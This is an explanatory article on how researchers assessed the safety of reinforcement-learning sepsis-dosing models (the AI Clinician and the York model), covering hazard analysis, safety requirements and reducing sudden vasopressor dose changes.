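# Safety assurance of the AI Clinician for sepsis before clinical use

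## The AI Clinician and what safety assurance means

The AI Clinician is a computer system that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs, such as norepinephrine, that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels) for adults with sepsis in intensive care. A team led from Imperial College London published it in 2018. The team built it from the records of about 17,000 intensive-care admissions in Boston, using reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a strategy for a series of decisions from the rewards that follow them. In 2020, before anyone had treated a patient on its advice, safety engineers at the University of York and a doctor in Bradford began to study how such a system could harm patients. The Imperial team later joined them. This kind of work, called safety assurance, aims to show with evidence that a system is safe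 enough for a stated use.

### Sepsis and the disputed dose

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's faulty response to an infection. *A dosing strategy model of deep deterministic policy gradient algorithm* reports 48.9 million cases worldwide in 2017 and about 11 million deaths, roughly a fifth of all deaths that year. Blood pressure often falls, so less oxygen reaches the tissues. Doctors raise it mainly with fluids, which refill the circulation, and vasopressors, which tighten the blood vessels. When fluids alone cannot maintain blood pressure, the patient has septic shock, and more than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital, according to Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*.

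The traditional approach is to aim for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mm Hg, give fluids until the patient stops improving (usually at least 30 mL per kilogram, or a little over two litres for someone who weighs 70 kg), and add vasopressors only if the shock persists. Little of this is well established, so there is no agreed correct dose for a program to copy. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), a reply to critics by the AI Clinician's makers, notes that randomised trials of different blood-pressure targets had found no difference in mortality, and that treatments that improve short-term numbers can leave patients worse off later. It adds that decades of research had left mostly unanswered how much fluid a given patient needs, when to start a vasopressor and how to balance the two. The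 aims of treatment can also conflict. *Levels of Autonomy & Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems* (Festor, Habli and colleagues, 2021) points out that large volumes of fluid may increase the heart's output for a while and raise the risk of kidney failure later.

### Learning a policy from records

A reinforcement-learning problem consists of states (here, the patient's condition), actions (the doses a doctor can give) and rewards (numbers that score what happens next). A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The program looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of future rewards, usually with a small discount on later ones. Most methods also assume the Markov property, which means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

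An invented ward has one state, low blood pressure, and two actions. Survival scores +100 and death scores −100. The records cover 100 patients. Doctors gave fluids to 80 of them, of whom 60 survived, for an average return of +50. They gave a vasopressor to the other 20, of whom 18 survived, for an average of +80. A reinforcement learning program trained on these records will learn to always give the vasopressor, although the doctors did so only a fifth of the time. Supervised learning, the more common kind of machine learning, trains a program to reproduce known answers and would here reproduce the doctors' habits. Reinforcement learning appeals to sepsis researchers because it can in principle find a better strategy among mediocre examples.

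Patients receive a series of doses, and a good dose may bring no immediate reward but move the patient into a state where survival is more likely. The program therefore estimates Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, which is the expected return from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. It then picks the action with the largest Q in each state.

### The 2018 system

In 2018 Komorowski, Celi and colleagues applied these terms to hospital data in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They used 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from one Boston hospital, and divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps. Each step had 48 variables, including age, vital signs, laboratory results and the treatments so far. A clustering algorithm grouped steps with similar values into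 750 states, and two more states represented discharge and death.

To define the possible actions, the team divided the non-zero doses of fluid and of vasopressor into four bands each, with equal numbers of doses, and added a fifth level for "none". The five levels of each drug make 25 combinations.

| Level | Fluid, mL per 4 hours | Vasopressor, µg/kg/min |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1–50 | 0.001–0.08 |
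| 3 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 4 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
| 5 | over 530 | over 0.45 |

The algorithm treats the 25 dose combinations as unordered labels, so a move from vasopressor level 1 to level 5 counts as no bigger a step than a move from level 1 to level 2.

The only reward came at the end of each patient's record, +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, late deaths counted nearly as much as early ones. The team counted how often each action led from one state to another and dropped transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so the system could choose only among treatments that doctors used fairly regularly. They then solved the resulting table by policy iteration, which starts from a random policy, calculates its value in every state, switches to a better action wherever one exists, and repeats until nothing changes.

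Despite the restriction to familiar treatments, the AI Clinician sometimes preferred actions that doctors seldom chose. Komorowski and colleagues reported in 2019 that its preferred action matched more than 5% of doctors' decisions in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, doctors chose that action at most 5% of the time, so the system's advice there rests on fewer recorded decisions. Overall, the policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. In a second database, used for testing and covering 79,073 admissions to 128 American intensive-care units, patients received vasopressors 17% of the time. Under the AI Clinician's policy, the figure would have been 30%.

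### Judging a policy that nobody has followed

Off-policy evaluation means estimating how well a policy would do from records of patients treated under a different one. The AI Clinician's developers used a form of importance sampling, which gives each record the weight

(probability that the new policy takes the recorded action) / (probability that the doctors took it).

In the invented ward, the policy "always give the vasopressor" gives the fluid patients a weight of 0/0.8 = 0 and the vasopressor patients a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. The weighted average return is +80, against +56 for what the doctors did. The estimate depends on only 20 patients, and one more death among them would lower it to +70. More seriously, if the doctors kept the vasopressor for patients who looked stronger in ways that weren't recorded, part of that +80 is due to the patients' strength rather than the drug.

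Longer treatment worsens the problem because the weights multiply from step to step. If doctors agree with the policy half the time, only about one patient in a thousand will have received its recommended treatment at all of the first ten steps, and patients in the Boston data averaged more than fourteen steps. The Imperial team reduced this problem by evaluating a softened policy, which takes the recommended action 99% of the time and splits the remaining 1% among the other actions. Records with a disagreement then keep a small weight instead of none.

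The team built 500 candidate models and kept the one whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence bound. On the second database, its median estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors, on the scale from −100 to +100. Mortality was also lowest among patients who received doses close to the recommended ones. Both findings are retrospective, and the patients whose doses were close to the recommendations may have been easier to treat.

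In a related 2019 critique, Jeter and colleagues observed that a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most runs of the evaluation. The Imperial team answered that the estimator, when applied to a zero-drug policy, discards everyone who received a drug and so averages over the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI Clinician could not have benefited in this way because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. This answers the simplest version of the objection, but the team also conceded that a high estimate can come from which patients the method counts, and a milder bias of the same kind might not show up in the average dose.

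In their 2019 reply, the developers called the AI Clinician "nowhere near ready as a medical device" and said that it would need prospective testing before clinical use. Wighton's earlier announcement for Imperial, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, had been hopeful about the system.

### The York model is a different system

Much of the York safety work concerns a second model, which writers often confuse with the AI Clinician. For example, *A dosing strategy model of deep deterministic policy gradient algorithm* attributes a deep Q-network system to teams at MIT and Imperial in late 2018. The system that appeared then was the AI Clinician, which used policy iteration. The deep Q-network comes from an earlier paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017), which shares two authors with the AI Clinician paper.

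Raghu's team also used four-hour steps and 25 actions, but instead of clustering patients' states they fed 48 variables directly into a neural network that returns an estimate of Q for each action. Training moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state. The team also included rewards during the stay. Each one-point rise in the SOFA score, which grades organ failure, subtracts 0.125, and a rise in lactate, a sign that tissues are short of oxygen, subtracts up to 2. The reward at the end of the stay is +15 for survival and −15 for death. The team cautioned against relying on the policy for the sickest patients, those with SOFA scores above 15, because data on them were scarce and their mortality was not lowest when doctors' doses matched the policy's. They also warned that their estimates of the policy's value might be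 unreliable.

Jia, Burden and colleagues at York adapted this network into the York model in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2020). They scored survival at 90 days instead of survival in hospital, because some patients who are unlikely to live choose to go home. They also removed the running count of time steps from the inputs, reasoning that doctors do not stop treating a patient merely because treatment has lasted a long time.

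| | AI Clinician (2018) | York model (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient state | One of 750 clusters | 47 variables, without clustering |
| Learning method | Policy iteration on a table of counted transitions | Double deep Q-network |
| Final reward | ±100, by 90-day survival | ±15, by 90-day survival |
| Rewards on the way | None | Changes in SOFA score and lactate |
| Actions | 25 | 25, on the same plan |

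Both models learned from MIMIC-III, and both recommend vasopressors more often than doctors gave them. A fault in one is therefore a good reason to look for it in the other, but how often it occurs in one is not an estimate of how often it occurs in the other.

### Good performance and safety

An estimated value is an average over patients, so a policy can score well and still endanger a minority of them. Suppose that doctors save 800 of 1,000 patients and a new policy saves 840, which gives values of 60 and 68 on the ±100 scale. The new policy would still score 68 if ten of its 160 deaths resulted from a dose that no doctor would have ordered. The AI Clinician's reward also gives the same +100 for a patient who survives with a stroke or failed kidneys as for one who recovers fully. In 2020 Jia and colleagues found that a learned policy had a higher estimated value than the doctors' but made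 many more abrupt changes in vasopressor dose.

Safety engineers start from the harm and work back to its causes. The terms they use have fixed meanings, which Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, applied to the York model:

- A **hazard** is a situation that could lead to patient harm if nobody controls it. Their main example is a sudden change in vasopressor dose. The body clears half of a dose of norepinephrine within seconds or minutes, so an abrupt cut can make blood pressure collapse, and an abrupt increase can drive it too high or disturb the heart's rhythm.
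- A **safety requirement** is a checkable condition that the model or the workflow must meet so that the hazard stays under control. For this hazard, sudden changes in the recommended dose must be about as rare as in doctors' own practice.
- A **safety barrier** is a control that stops a cause from producing the hazard, or the hazard from producing harm. A training penalty on large dose jumps can serve as one, and so can the alarm on an infusion pump.
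- A **safety case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A case for a model that advises a consultant would not cover the same model in control of a pump.

Safety cases are mandatory in British defence, nuclear power and railways, and the National Health Service's clinical safety standards in England require them for health IT. But Jia and colleagues observe that those standards assume that people program the software explicitly.

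### Why existing practice fits learned systems badly

Habli and colleagues used the AI Clinician to show the limits of checking medical software against a specification. Engineers can do this for critical software such as the code in a pacemaker or an infusion pump, which has so far had narrow functions and predictable behaviour. Nobody can write a complete specification for treating sepsis, because doctors disagree about best practice and the system receives only part of the information a doctor has. For example, the electronic record never includes the fluid a patient loses through the skin and breath. The system might also recommend more fluid when anyone at the bedside can see that the patient already has too much. A doctor may dismiss an implausible blood result as a laboratory error, while the system may treat it as real. Habli and colleagues were also concerned about the Markov assumption,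 because a system that ignores the patient's earlier states could recommend sudden changes in vasopressor dose, against normal practice.

Habli, Lawton and Porter think that relying on a doctor to make the final decision leads to a dilemma. If doctors form their own view of every case, the system adds little. If they accept its advice blindly, they neither really control the decision nor understand it. Either way, safety assurance has to cover the doctor as well as the software. The dilemma may be too stark, because doctors could check closely only when the advice looks odd. But this works only if dangerous advice does look odd to a busy doctor, which experiments would need to test.

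They also object that most safety cases are static. A new system changes how staff work, and treatments and diseases change too, so the assumptions in the original case become outdated. They call for dynamic assurance, in which hospitals keep collecting evidence after deployment and revise the case. Part of this argument concerns software that adapts in use, and it applies less to the 2018 policy, which the team stopped updating once training ended. The part about changing practice applies fully, because the policy was learned from Boston records of 2001 to 2012 and reflects how clinicians worked in those years.

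Reinforcement learning poses its own difficulties. Festor and colleagues noted in 2021 that there is no gold standard for assessing a sepsis policy. Trial and error on patients is unethical, and no simulator is accurate enough to replace them. Some effects of a dose appear within minutes, but the patient's final outcome may not be known for weeks.

### Who did which analysis, 2020 to 2022

The first two analyses of dosing behaviour, from York and Bradford, examined the York model. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) published the first such analysis of the AI Clinician itself in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. The team, which included three of the system's developers, acknowledged that they had some retrospective evidence of its effectiveness but had so far done little to assess its safety. They followed AMLAS, York's staged method for assuring machine-learning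 components. The joint project also ran a simulation study with 40 doctors, described in the University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician*.

| Date | Analysts | System | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | Habli and colleagues (York, Bradford) | AI Clinician | Argument about accountability and assurance |
| 2020 | Jia and colleagues (York, Bradford) | York model | Measuring and reducing sudden vasopressor changes |
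| March 2021 | Jia and colleagues (York, Bradford) | York model | Hazard analysis of the clinical workflow, with a partial safety case |
| September 2021 | Festor and colleagues (Imperial, York) | AI Clinician | Levels of autonomy and the evidence they call for |
| July 2022 | Festor and colleagues (Imperial, York) | AI Clinician | Tests in four unsafe dosing scenarios, then retraining |

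## Finding the hazards in the clinical workflow

The York model only produces numbers, so a bad number can harm a patient only if a doctor orders the dose and a nurse sets the pump. Jia and colleagues therefore began their 2021 hazard analysis by drawing the clinical workflow around the model. They then checked every step for errors that could affect the model's advice or the dose given. The team consisted of two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and one intensive-care consultant.

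### The doctor proposes first

The workflow begins with screening. Staff suspect sepsis when a patient's early warning score, which grades abnormal vital signs, is above 3 and the patient also has at least one "red flag", such as a newly altered mental state. The treatment that follows comes from published sepsis guidance, and the model enters when the team has to choose doses of fluids and vasopressors:

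1. A doctor proposes doses of both, following current practice.
2. The model recommends its own doses from the patient's data, and the doctor sees them.
3. The doctor makes the final decision.
4. A nurse gives the drugs and adjusts them at the bedside, within the general limits the doctor has set.

The doctor commits to a dose before seeing the recommendation, whereas most advisory systems in hospitals show theirs straight away for the doctor to accept or change. This lets a later pilot study compare what the doctor intended with what they did after seeing the advice. Jia (2021), in *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare*, a doctoral thesis that contains the full analysis, suggests counting the cases in which a doctor's correct proposal becomes an incorrect decision. Many such cases would point to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough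 checking. These cases will be hard to count for sepsis because there is no agreed correct dose. A study could easily show that doctors moved towards the model's dose, but often could not show whether they were wrong to do so.

The team meant this order to be temporary. If evaluation created enough trust in the model, doctors could use it like any other advisory system, without proposing a dose first. They would then have no dose of their own to compare with the model's, so the hospital would need to reassess how likely they are to accept a bad recommendation.

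### Five guidewords

To find the hazards, the team used SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), a method that Pumfrey (1999), in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, adapted from one used in chemical plants. Chemical engineers examine the flow through each pipe and ask what would happen if it departed from the plan. SHARD asks the same about the information that passes from one activity to the next, with five guidewords:

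- **Omission:** nothing arrives when something should.
- **Commission:** something arrives when nothing should.
- **Early:** it arrives sooner than intended.
- **Late:** it arrives later than intended.
- **Incorrect:** it arrives with the wrong content.

Each guideword suggests deviations, which are ways the flow could depart from what the designers intended. A deviation needs further work only if it has a plausible cause and could contribute to harm. Pumfrey first gave the guidewords precise meanings for each type of data, but engineers in a trial spent much of their time revising the definitions. He went back to a few general words, mainly to start a discussion.

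Jia and colleagues applied the guidewords to giving the vasopressor, the last activity in the workflow, and found six hazards. Jia's thesis lists the possible harm from each and grades its severity on a five-point scale (minor, significant, considerable, major, catastrophic).

| Guideword | Hazard | Possible harm | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | No vasopressor given | Blood pressure stays low | Considerable |
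| Commission | Unnecessary vasopressor given | Disturbed heart rhythm, for example | Considerable |
| Incorrect | Wrong vasopressor given | Adverse drug effect | Considerable or major |
| Incorrect | Wrong dose given | "Potential danger to the patient" | Considerable |
| Incorrect | Sudden change of dose | Very low or very high blood pressure, stroke | Considerable or major |
| Late | Vasopressor given late | Blood pressure stays low, or death becomes more likely | Considerable |

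The model recommends only an amount, expressed as the equivalent dose of norepinephrine, so it cannot recommend the wrong drug, but it can contribute to the other hazards.

"Early" produced no hazard because the team left it out. Researchers were still studying whether doctors should start vasopressors sooner in sepsis, so the team did not want to classify an early start as an error. This is understandable, but it departs from the normal method, in which Pumfrey tells analysts to write "not applicable" when a guideword has no sensible meaning for a flow. "Early" has a clear meaning for vasopressors, and the dispute is about whether starting them early does harm. This omission matters for the York model, which recommends vasopressors more often than doctors gave them. The analysis covers unnecessary recommendations under "incorrect", but it has no category for recommendations that are merely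 too early.

### The causes of a sudden change

Checking each dose on its own can catch a wrong dose, but it will miss a dangerously sudden change between doses. Suppose a patient needs 0.5 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine on Monday and none by Wednesday. Both doses may be right for their day, but going from one to the other in a single step could make the patient's blood pressure collapse.

The team searched for the hazard's causes by working backwards from the nurse at the bedside to the entry of the patient's data. Pumfrey recommends this direction because a system can do harm only through its outputs, so analysts save effort by ignoring internal errors that never lead to a dangerous output. He also found that analysts are better at suggesting causes for a known failure than at predicting the effects of a small fault.

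They listed 19 causes, which fall into four groups.

| Group | Causes of a sudden change in vasopressor dose |
|---|---|
| Equipment (3) | The line kinks; the pump fails; the line comes away from the patient |
| Staff (6) | Someone forgets to add the drug, so the syringe holds only saline; a nurse prepares the wrong dose; a nurse adjusts the dose badly; a doctor does not check the current dose; a doctor proposes a sharp change and carries it through; a doctor accepts a sharp change from the model |
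| Input data (5) | The data become corrupted; staff enter another patient's data; staff enter wrong values, for example in the wrong units; another patient's test results arrive; incorrect test results arrive |
| Model (5) | The inputs do not describe the patient well enough; the reward is too coarse; the cost function is unsuitable; the settings are badly tuned; the training data are unsuitable |

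The groups overlap a little. A pump can fail because of an electrical fault or because someone fitted the syringe badly.

Only five of the 19 causes lie in the model, but that count can't show how much of the risk comes from the model, because the analysis grades how severe the harm could be and gives no likelihood for any cause. A kinked line may be common but quickly noticed, while a badly designed reward could affect the advice for every patient.

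The detailed tables in Jia's thesis also list the causes of a sudden drop and a sudden rise separately. All three equipment faults, and the syringe of plain saline, appear only as causes of a drop, because each interrupts the supply of the drug. A sudden rise has to come from staff, data or the model. An alarm for a blocked line therefore protects against some sudden drops but not against a rise that a doctor has ordered.

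### How an error passes from step to step

For each activity, SHARD separates errors that arrive from the previous activity, errors that arise within it, and errors that it passes on. In an invented case that shows how these connect, a patient in Bradford has an arterial blood oxygen level of 10 kPa, which is about 75 mm Hg. British hospitals usually report this level in kilopascals, and American hospitals use mm Hg.

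1. **Data entry.** Someone types "10" into a field that expects mm Hg.
2. **Processing.** The model treats the patient as having almost no oxygen in the blood.
3. **Recommendation.** The model recommends the highest band of vasopressor for a patient who has been receiving none.
4. **Final decision.** The doctor, who is busy and has come to trust the model, orders the dose without checking the current one.
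5. **Administration.** The nurse gives the dose as ordered, and the patient's blood pressure rises dangerously.

The error in step 1 passes through every later activity. The doctor adds a second error in step 4 by missing the jump. If the doctor had noticed it, the patient would have been safe even though the data and the recommendation were both wrong.

An error can also change type as it moves through the workflow. If someone enters text where the model requires a number, the input is incorrect. The program may then crash and produce no recommendation, which is an omission. The doctor waits for the advice, and the patient gets the vasopressor late. An assessor who looked only for delays in the doctor's or nurse's work would not find the input error that caused the delay.

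### From the boundary to the requirements

The engineers who build the model cannot control what happens after it gives its advice. Jia and colleagues therefore looked for a failure in the model's advice to the doctor that could lead to the hazard, and defined it as the model recommending a sharp change in dose.

This failure does not always lead to the hazard, because the doctor may reject the recommendation or the nurse may raise the dose gradually over the four hours before the next recommendation. A sudden change can also reach the patient when the model has worked correctly, for example because the line has come loose. But the boundary failure is the part of the problem that engineers can reduce by changing the model, and they can test for it without treating anyone.

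The team wrote one requirement, R0, for the boundary failure and five more for the causes inside the model. The cost function is the quantity that training is designed to minimize, and hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose rather than values the model learns.

| Requirement | Cause it addresses | The team's first answer |
|---|---|---|
| **R0:** Sudden changes in the recommended dose must be close to clinicians' practice | The boundary failure itself | A comparison with doctors' doses, after training |
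| **R1:** The inputs must be sufficient to control sudden changes | Inadequate inputs | 47 variables, including vital signs and treatments received |
| **R2:** The reward must recognise the desired clinical outcome | Coarse reward | Survival at 90 days, plus changes in organ failure and lactate |
| **R3:** The cost function must penalise hazardous behaviour | Unsuitable cost function | The usual training error, plus a penalty on extreme Q-values |
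| **R4:** Engineers must optimise the hyperparameters on separate validation data | Badly tuned settings | Manual tuning on 2,149 patients |
| **R5:** Recognised criteria must define the patient group | Unsuitable training data | The Sepsis-3 definition: suspected infection with a SOFA score of at least 2 |

Under the Markov assumption, a model uses only the patient's present state, so it may change the dose abruptly. R1 addresses this concern, which Jia and colleagues shared with Habli's team in 2020.

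The team's first answer to R3 shows how weak some of these requirements are. The penalty applied when the model's estimate of a treatment's value became too extreme, regardless of how far the dose had moved, so it could not directly discourage the hazard the team was studying. The team still counted R3 as satisfied at this stage. "Sufficient" in R1 and "appropriate" in the original wording of R2 and R3 allow this kind of answer. A stricter R3 would have specified the behaviour to penalise, and the team did add a penalty on large dose jumps later, after testing the model.

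R0 is the requirement that tests the result directly. Pumfrey says that a SHARD analysis sets requirements but gives no evidence that the finished system meets them, and Jia and colleagues accepted that satisfying R1 to R5 on paper would not be enough. But R0 does not specify how close the model's results must be to the doctors'. The team later judged that a revised model met R0 when 8% of patients had a large jump, compared with 3% under their doctors. That judgement would have been much easier to defend if the team had set a limit before the test.

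The other causes fall outside R0 to R5. Jia and colleagues left the five input-data causes to the designers of the user interface. For the equipment and staff causes, they relied partly on existing safeguards, such as pump alarms and nurses who question an order. They set aside the case in which the doctor's own first proposal contains the sharp change, because their study was about the model.

### Doctors as the benchmark

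Tying R0 to doctors' practice is practical because nobody knows the correct dose for every patient, but hospital records show that doctors normally change doses gradually. The model can still recommend different doses from the doctors', as long as it does not change doses abruptly too often. Requiring it to copy doctors would remove the reason for using reinforcement learning.

However, a model could make jumps at a similar rate to doctors and still be less safe. If doctors make a large change in 30 of 1,000 patients, all in emergencies that justify it, a model that makes large changes in 30 stable patients would match their rate but could be far more dangerous. R0 would need to compare jumps among similar patients to detect this.

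A requirement to stay "close to clinicians' practice" would be a poor safeguard against untreated low blood pressure, because doctors often leave it untreated. In the same Boston database, Festor and colleagues found that doctors gave no vasopressor and little or no fluid at 54% of the recorded points when mean arterial pressure was below 55 mm Hg. Some of those decisions may have been deliberate, since the patients tended to be less ill in other ways. The requirement works better for sudden changes because doctors already agree that those are dangerous.

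### Fluids left out

The York model recommends fluid and vasopressor together, but the published analysis covers only the vasopressor. Jia and colleagues say that fluids can be analysed in a similar way. The guidewords would certainly work for some fluid hazards, such as giving no fluid or giving it late.

Other fluid hazards would be harder to find by repeating the vasopressor analysis. Norepinephrine acts within minutes, so comparing two consecutive doses makes sense. Too much fluid can build up over days through doses that each look acceptable, so an analyst would have to examine the running total. Some hazards also depend on both treatments. A vasopressor may raise the blood pressure of a patient who is badly short of fluid while the shortage remains untreated, and separate analyses of fluids and vasopressors could both miss this.

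Fixing only the vasopressor advice is also risky. Each action sets both the vasopressor and fluid doses, so training the model to avoid vasopressor jumps can change the fluid it recommends. The team had no fluid hazards to test for, so it had no requirement for checking whether the fluid advice had become worse.

### Who was in the room

Guidewords prompt people to think of errors, but people still need to know enough to recognise them. Pumfrey expected any SHARD analysis to miss some errors that could occur. In one of his trials, five engineers spent two days on part of an aircraft's electronics and analysed only seven information flows. They confirmed a suspected hazard that an earlier analysis had not described, which is some evidence that the method works. But many questions came up that nobody present could answer, so the engineers made assumptions, some of which later proved wrong.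 Pumfrey concluded that very small teams are prone to bias, although he found that two people with different expertise worked better than one alone.

The York team had one clinician and no nurse, although a nurse carries out the last activity and adjusts the drug at the bedside. It also had no specialist in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and with each other, although Jia and colleagues themselves include such specialists in the minimum team for such a project. This gap is most serious for automation bias, which the analysis lists as a reason for accepting a bad recommendation but does not break down further. A human-factors specialist might have asked how the screen displays the current dose, or what doctors do at the end of a night shift.

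The workflow diagram also limits the analysis, because the team looked for errors in the activities it showed. Jia found that hospitals often define clinical pathways loosely, with many unstated assumptions, and that quite different versions exist for the same condition. She recommends defining the pathway precisely and checking it with clinicians before the hazard analysis. A hospital that adopted the York analysis would need to recheck it against its own practice.

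### Starting from a list of dangerous doses

According to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands*, the AI Clinician's developers also wanted to use safety engineers' methods, and Jia worked with them. But Festor and colleagues began their tests of the AI Clinician by using expert opinion and published research to write four short scenarios in which a patient receives too little or too much of a drug.

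Such a list is quicker to use and gives more detail about doses. It covers both fluids and vasopressors, and it links each dangerous dose to measurements such as blood pressure, so a program can count how often a policy recommends one. The York analysis includes "wrong dose" among its hazards but does not specify which dose is wrong for which patient.

The list gives much less information about why a dangerous dose might occur. It does not cover data errors, pump faults or a doctor's reasons for accepting the advice, so a bad result would not show what to repair. It is also harder to see what the experts forgot, because a list of four scenarios does not show where a fifth might be missing. In a SHARD table, the row for "early" is kept even though it has no hazard, and it gives a reason that a reader can dispute.

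None of the four scenarios covers a change between consecutive doses. If a patient's mean arterial pressure stayed at 70 mm Hg, a policy could switch between no vasopressor and the maximum dose every four hours and still pass all four tests, because they treat those doses as dangerous only when blood pressure is very low or very high. The guidewords led the York team to this hazard, but the team would still need clinical experts to say which single doses are dangerous, and for whom.

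## Measuring and reducing sudden changes in vasopressor dose

Jia and colleagues tested the York model for sudden dose changes in 2020 and reused the results in 2021 to judge whether the model met R0. The model recommended a jump of more than 0.75 µg/kg/min for 35% of test patients, while the patients' own doctors made such a jump for about 3%. After the team changed the model's inputs and training, its figure fell to 8%.

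### A fast drug and a four-hour step

Norepinephrine has a half-life of seconds to minutes. If the body clears half of it every two minutes, only about 3% remains ten minutes after the pump stops. By then, a patient who depended on the drug may have dangerously low blood pressure. Fluids have a half-life of hours, so the team limited the experiment to vasopressors.

Even planned reductions in vasopressor dose can cause low blood pressure. Jia and colleagues cite a randomised trial in patients recovering from septic shock on two vasopressors, norepinephrine and vasopressin. Low blood pressure was more common when doctors reduced the norepinephrine first, and the difference was large enough for the researchers to stop the trial early.

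The York model gives advice every four hours. Jia writes in her thesis that there is no "right" interval, and that the team chose four hours because doses can change appreciably in that time and because it allowed a direct comparison with the earlier model. But vasopressors act fast, and a four-hour interval can hide gradual changes in dose. Raghu and colleagues, whose design the York team adapted, recorded only the highest vasopressor dose in each four-hour window. If a nurse raises the dose from 0 to 0.8 in ten small steps within one window, the record shows 0 followed by 0.8, as if the nurse had raised it all at once. The doctors' 3% may therefore include patients whose dose changed gradually.

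Shorter time steps would distinguish the two cases. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) compares policies trained with steps of one, two, four and eight hours, so repeating the York count with shorter steps would be feasible.

### Counting jumps in 2,160 patients

The York papers number the five vasopressor levels from 0 to 4 and represent each by the median of the doses recorded in it. All doses are in µg/kg/min of norepinephrine or its equivalent.

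| Level | Range | Median | Size of a jump to or from level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.786 |
| 1 | 0.002–0.079 | 0.04 | 0.746 |
| 2 | 0.08–0.2 | 0.135 | 0.651 |
| 3 | 0.201–0.449 | 0.27 | 0.516 |
| 4 | 0.45–1.005 | 0.786 | 0 |

The team had kept the records of 2,160 patients out of training. For each of them it calculated

largest jump = max over t of |v(t) − v(t−1)|,

where v(t) is the median dose for the level at step t. It did this once with the doses that doctors gave and once with the doses that the model recommended. A patient counted as having a sudden major change if the largest jump exceeded 0.75. Doctors usually regard a dose above 0.5 as high and rarely go above 1.0, so a change of this size takes a patient from no drug to a very high dose, or back, in one step.

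| Policy | Patients with a jump above 0.75 | Share of patients | Share of steps with any vasopressor | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 57 or 60 | 3% | 15% | 7.16 |
| York model, unmodified | 756 | 35% | 38% | 10.9 |
| York model, modified | 170 | 8% | 24% | 8.07 |

The 2020 paper reports that doctors made large dose changes for 57 patients, and the 2021 paper reports 60. The first counts changes of exactly 0.786 and the second counts changes above 0.75, but with these medians both definitions select the same patients. The 2021 paper also reports 2,100 patients without a large change, so it may have rounded both numbers. The discrepancy has almost no effect on the comparison, since both counts are about 3% of patients.

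Jia and colleagues applied the usual check of a sepsis policy, plotting mortality against the gap between the recommended dose and the dose given. Mortality was lowest where the two agreed, which they took as a sign that the unmodified policy was valid. The modified policy gave the same result, so the check could not distinguish a policy with 756 large jumps in dose from one with 170.

Other sepsis models have the same fault. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (Fang, Liu and Gong, 2024) examined a policy that chooses doses from a continuous range instead of five levels. Changes above 0.75 made up 21% of its recommendations, compared with 2.45% for doctors. These percentages refer to recommendations rather than patients, so they are not directly comparable with York's. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024), which presents a simulated environment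 for comparing learning algorithms, warns that policies based only on the patient's current state may change vasopressor doses suddenly and often.

### A new input

The team made two changes. It first added an input for the change in vasopressor dose from the previous dose, to help the model take the recent course of treatment into account, in line with R1. The model still had 48 inputs, like Raghu's, because the team had already removed the count of time steps.

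The new input can help more if the model also receives the current dose. For example, if two patients' doses have not changed since the last step, the new input is zero for both, even if one is receiving no vasopressor and the other is receiving 0.786. A recommendation of 0.786 would be a dangerous jump for the first patient but no change for the second. Without the current dose, the model would have to infer it from signs such as blood pressure.

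Published accounts disagree on whether the model's inputs include the doses given by doctors. Jia and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the inputs include the "fluids and vasopressors received". Carey, McInerney and colleagues (2022), who rebuilt the York model with Jia's help, state in *Fair Reinforcement Learning for Maternal Sepsis Treatment* that these doses are not among its inputs. If they are right, it is harder to argue that the inputs are sufficient to control sudden changes, as R1 requires.

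### A new penalty

The second change was to the loss, which the York requirements call the cost function. The modified loss is

L(θ) = E[(Q_target − Q(s, a; θ))²] + λ₁ · max(|Q(s, a; θ)| − 20, 0) + λ₂ · max(|V_change| − 0.75, 0).

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and E means an average over recorded steps. Each of the three terms has its own job:

- The first is the ordinary training error, the squared gap between the network's estimate for an action and the target for that estimate.
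- The second is the penalty on extreme Q-values, which comes from Raghu and colleagues. It applies above 20 and below −20.
- The third is York's addition. V_change is the dose that the model recommends minus the dose at the previous step, and the penalty applies when the difference is more than 0.75 in either direction.

The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each penalty. With the median doses, the third term is 0.036λ₂ for a jump between levels 0 and 4, because 0.786 − 0.75 = 0.036, and zero for every other change.

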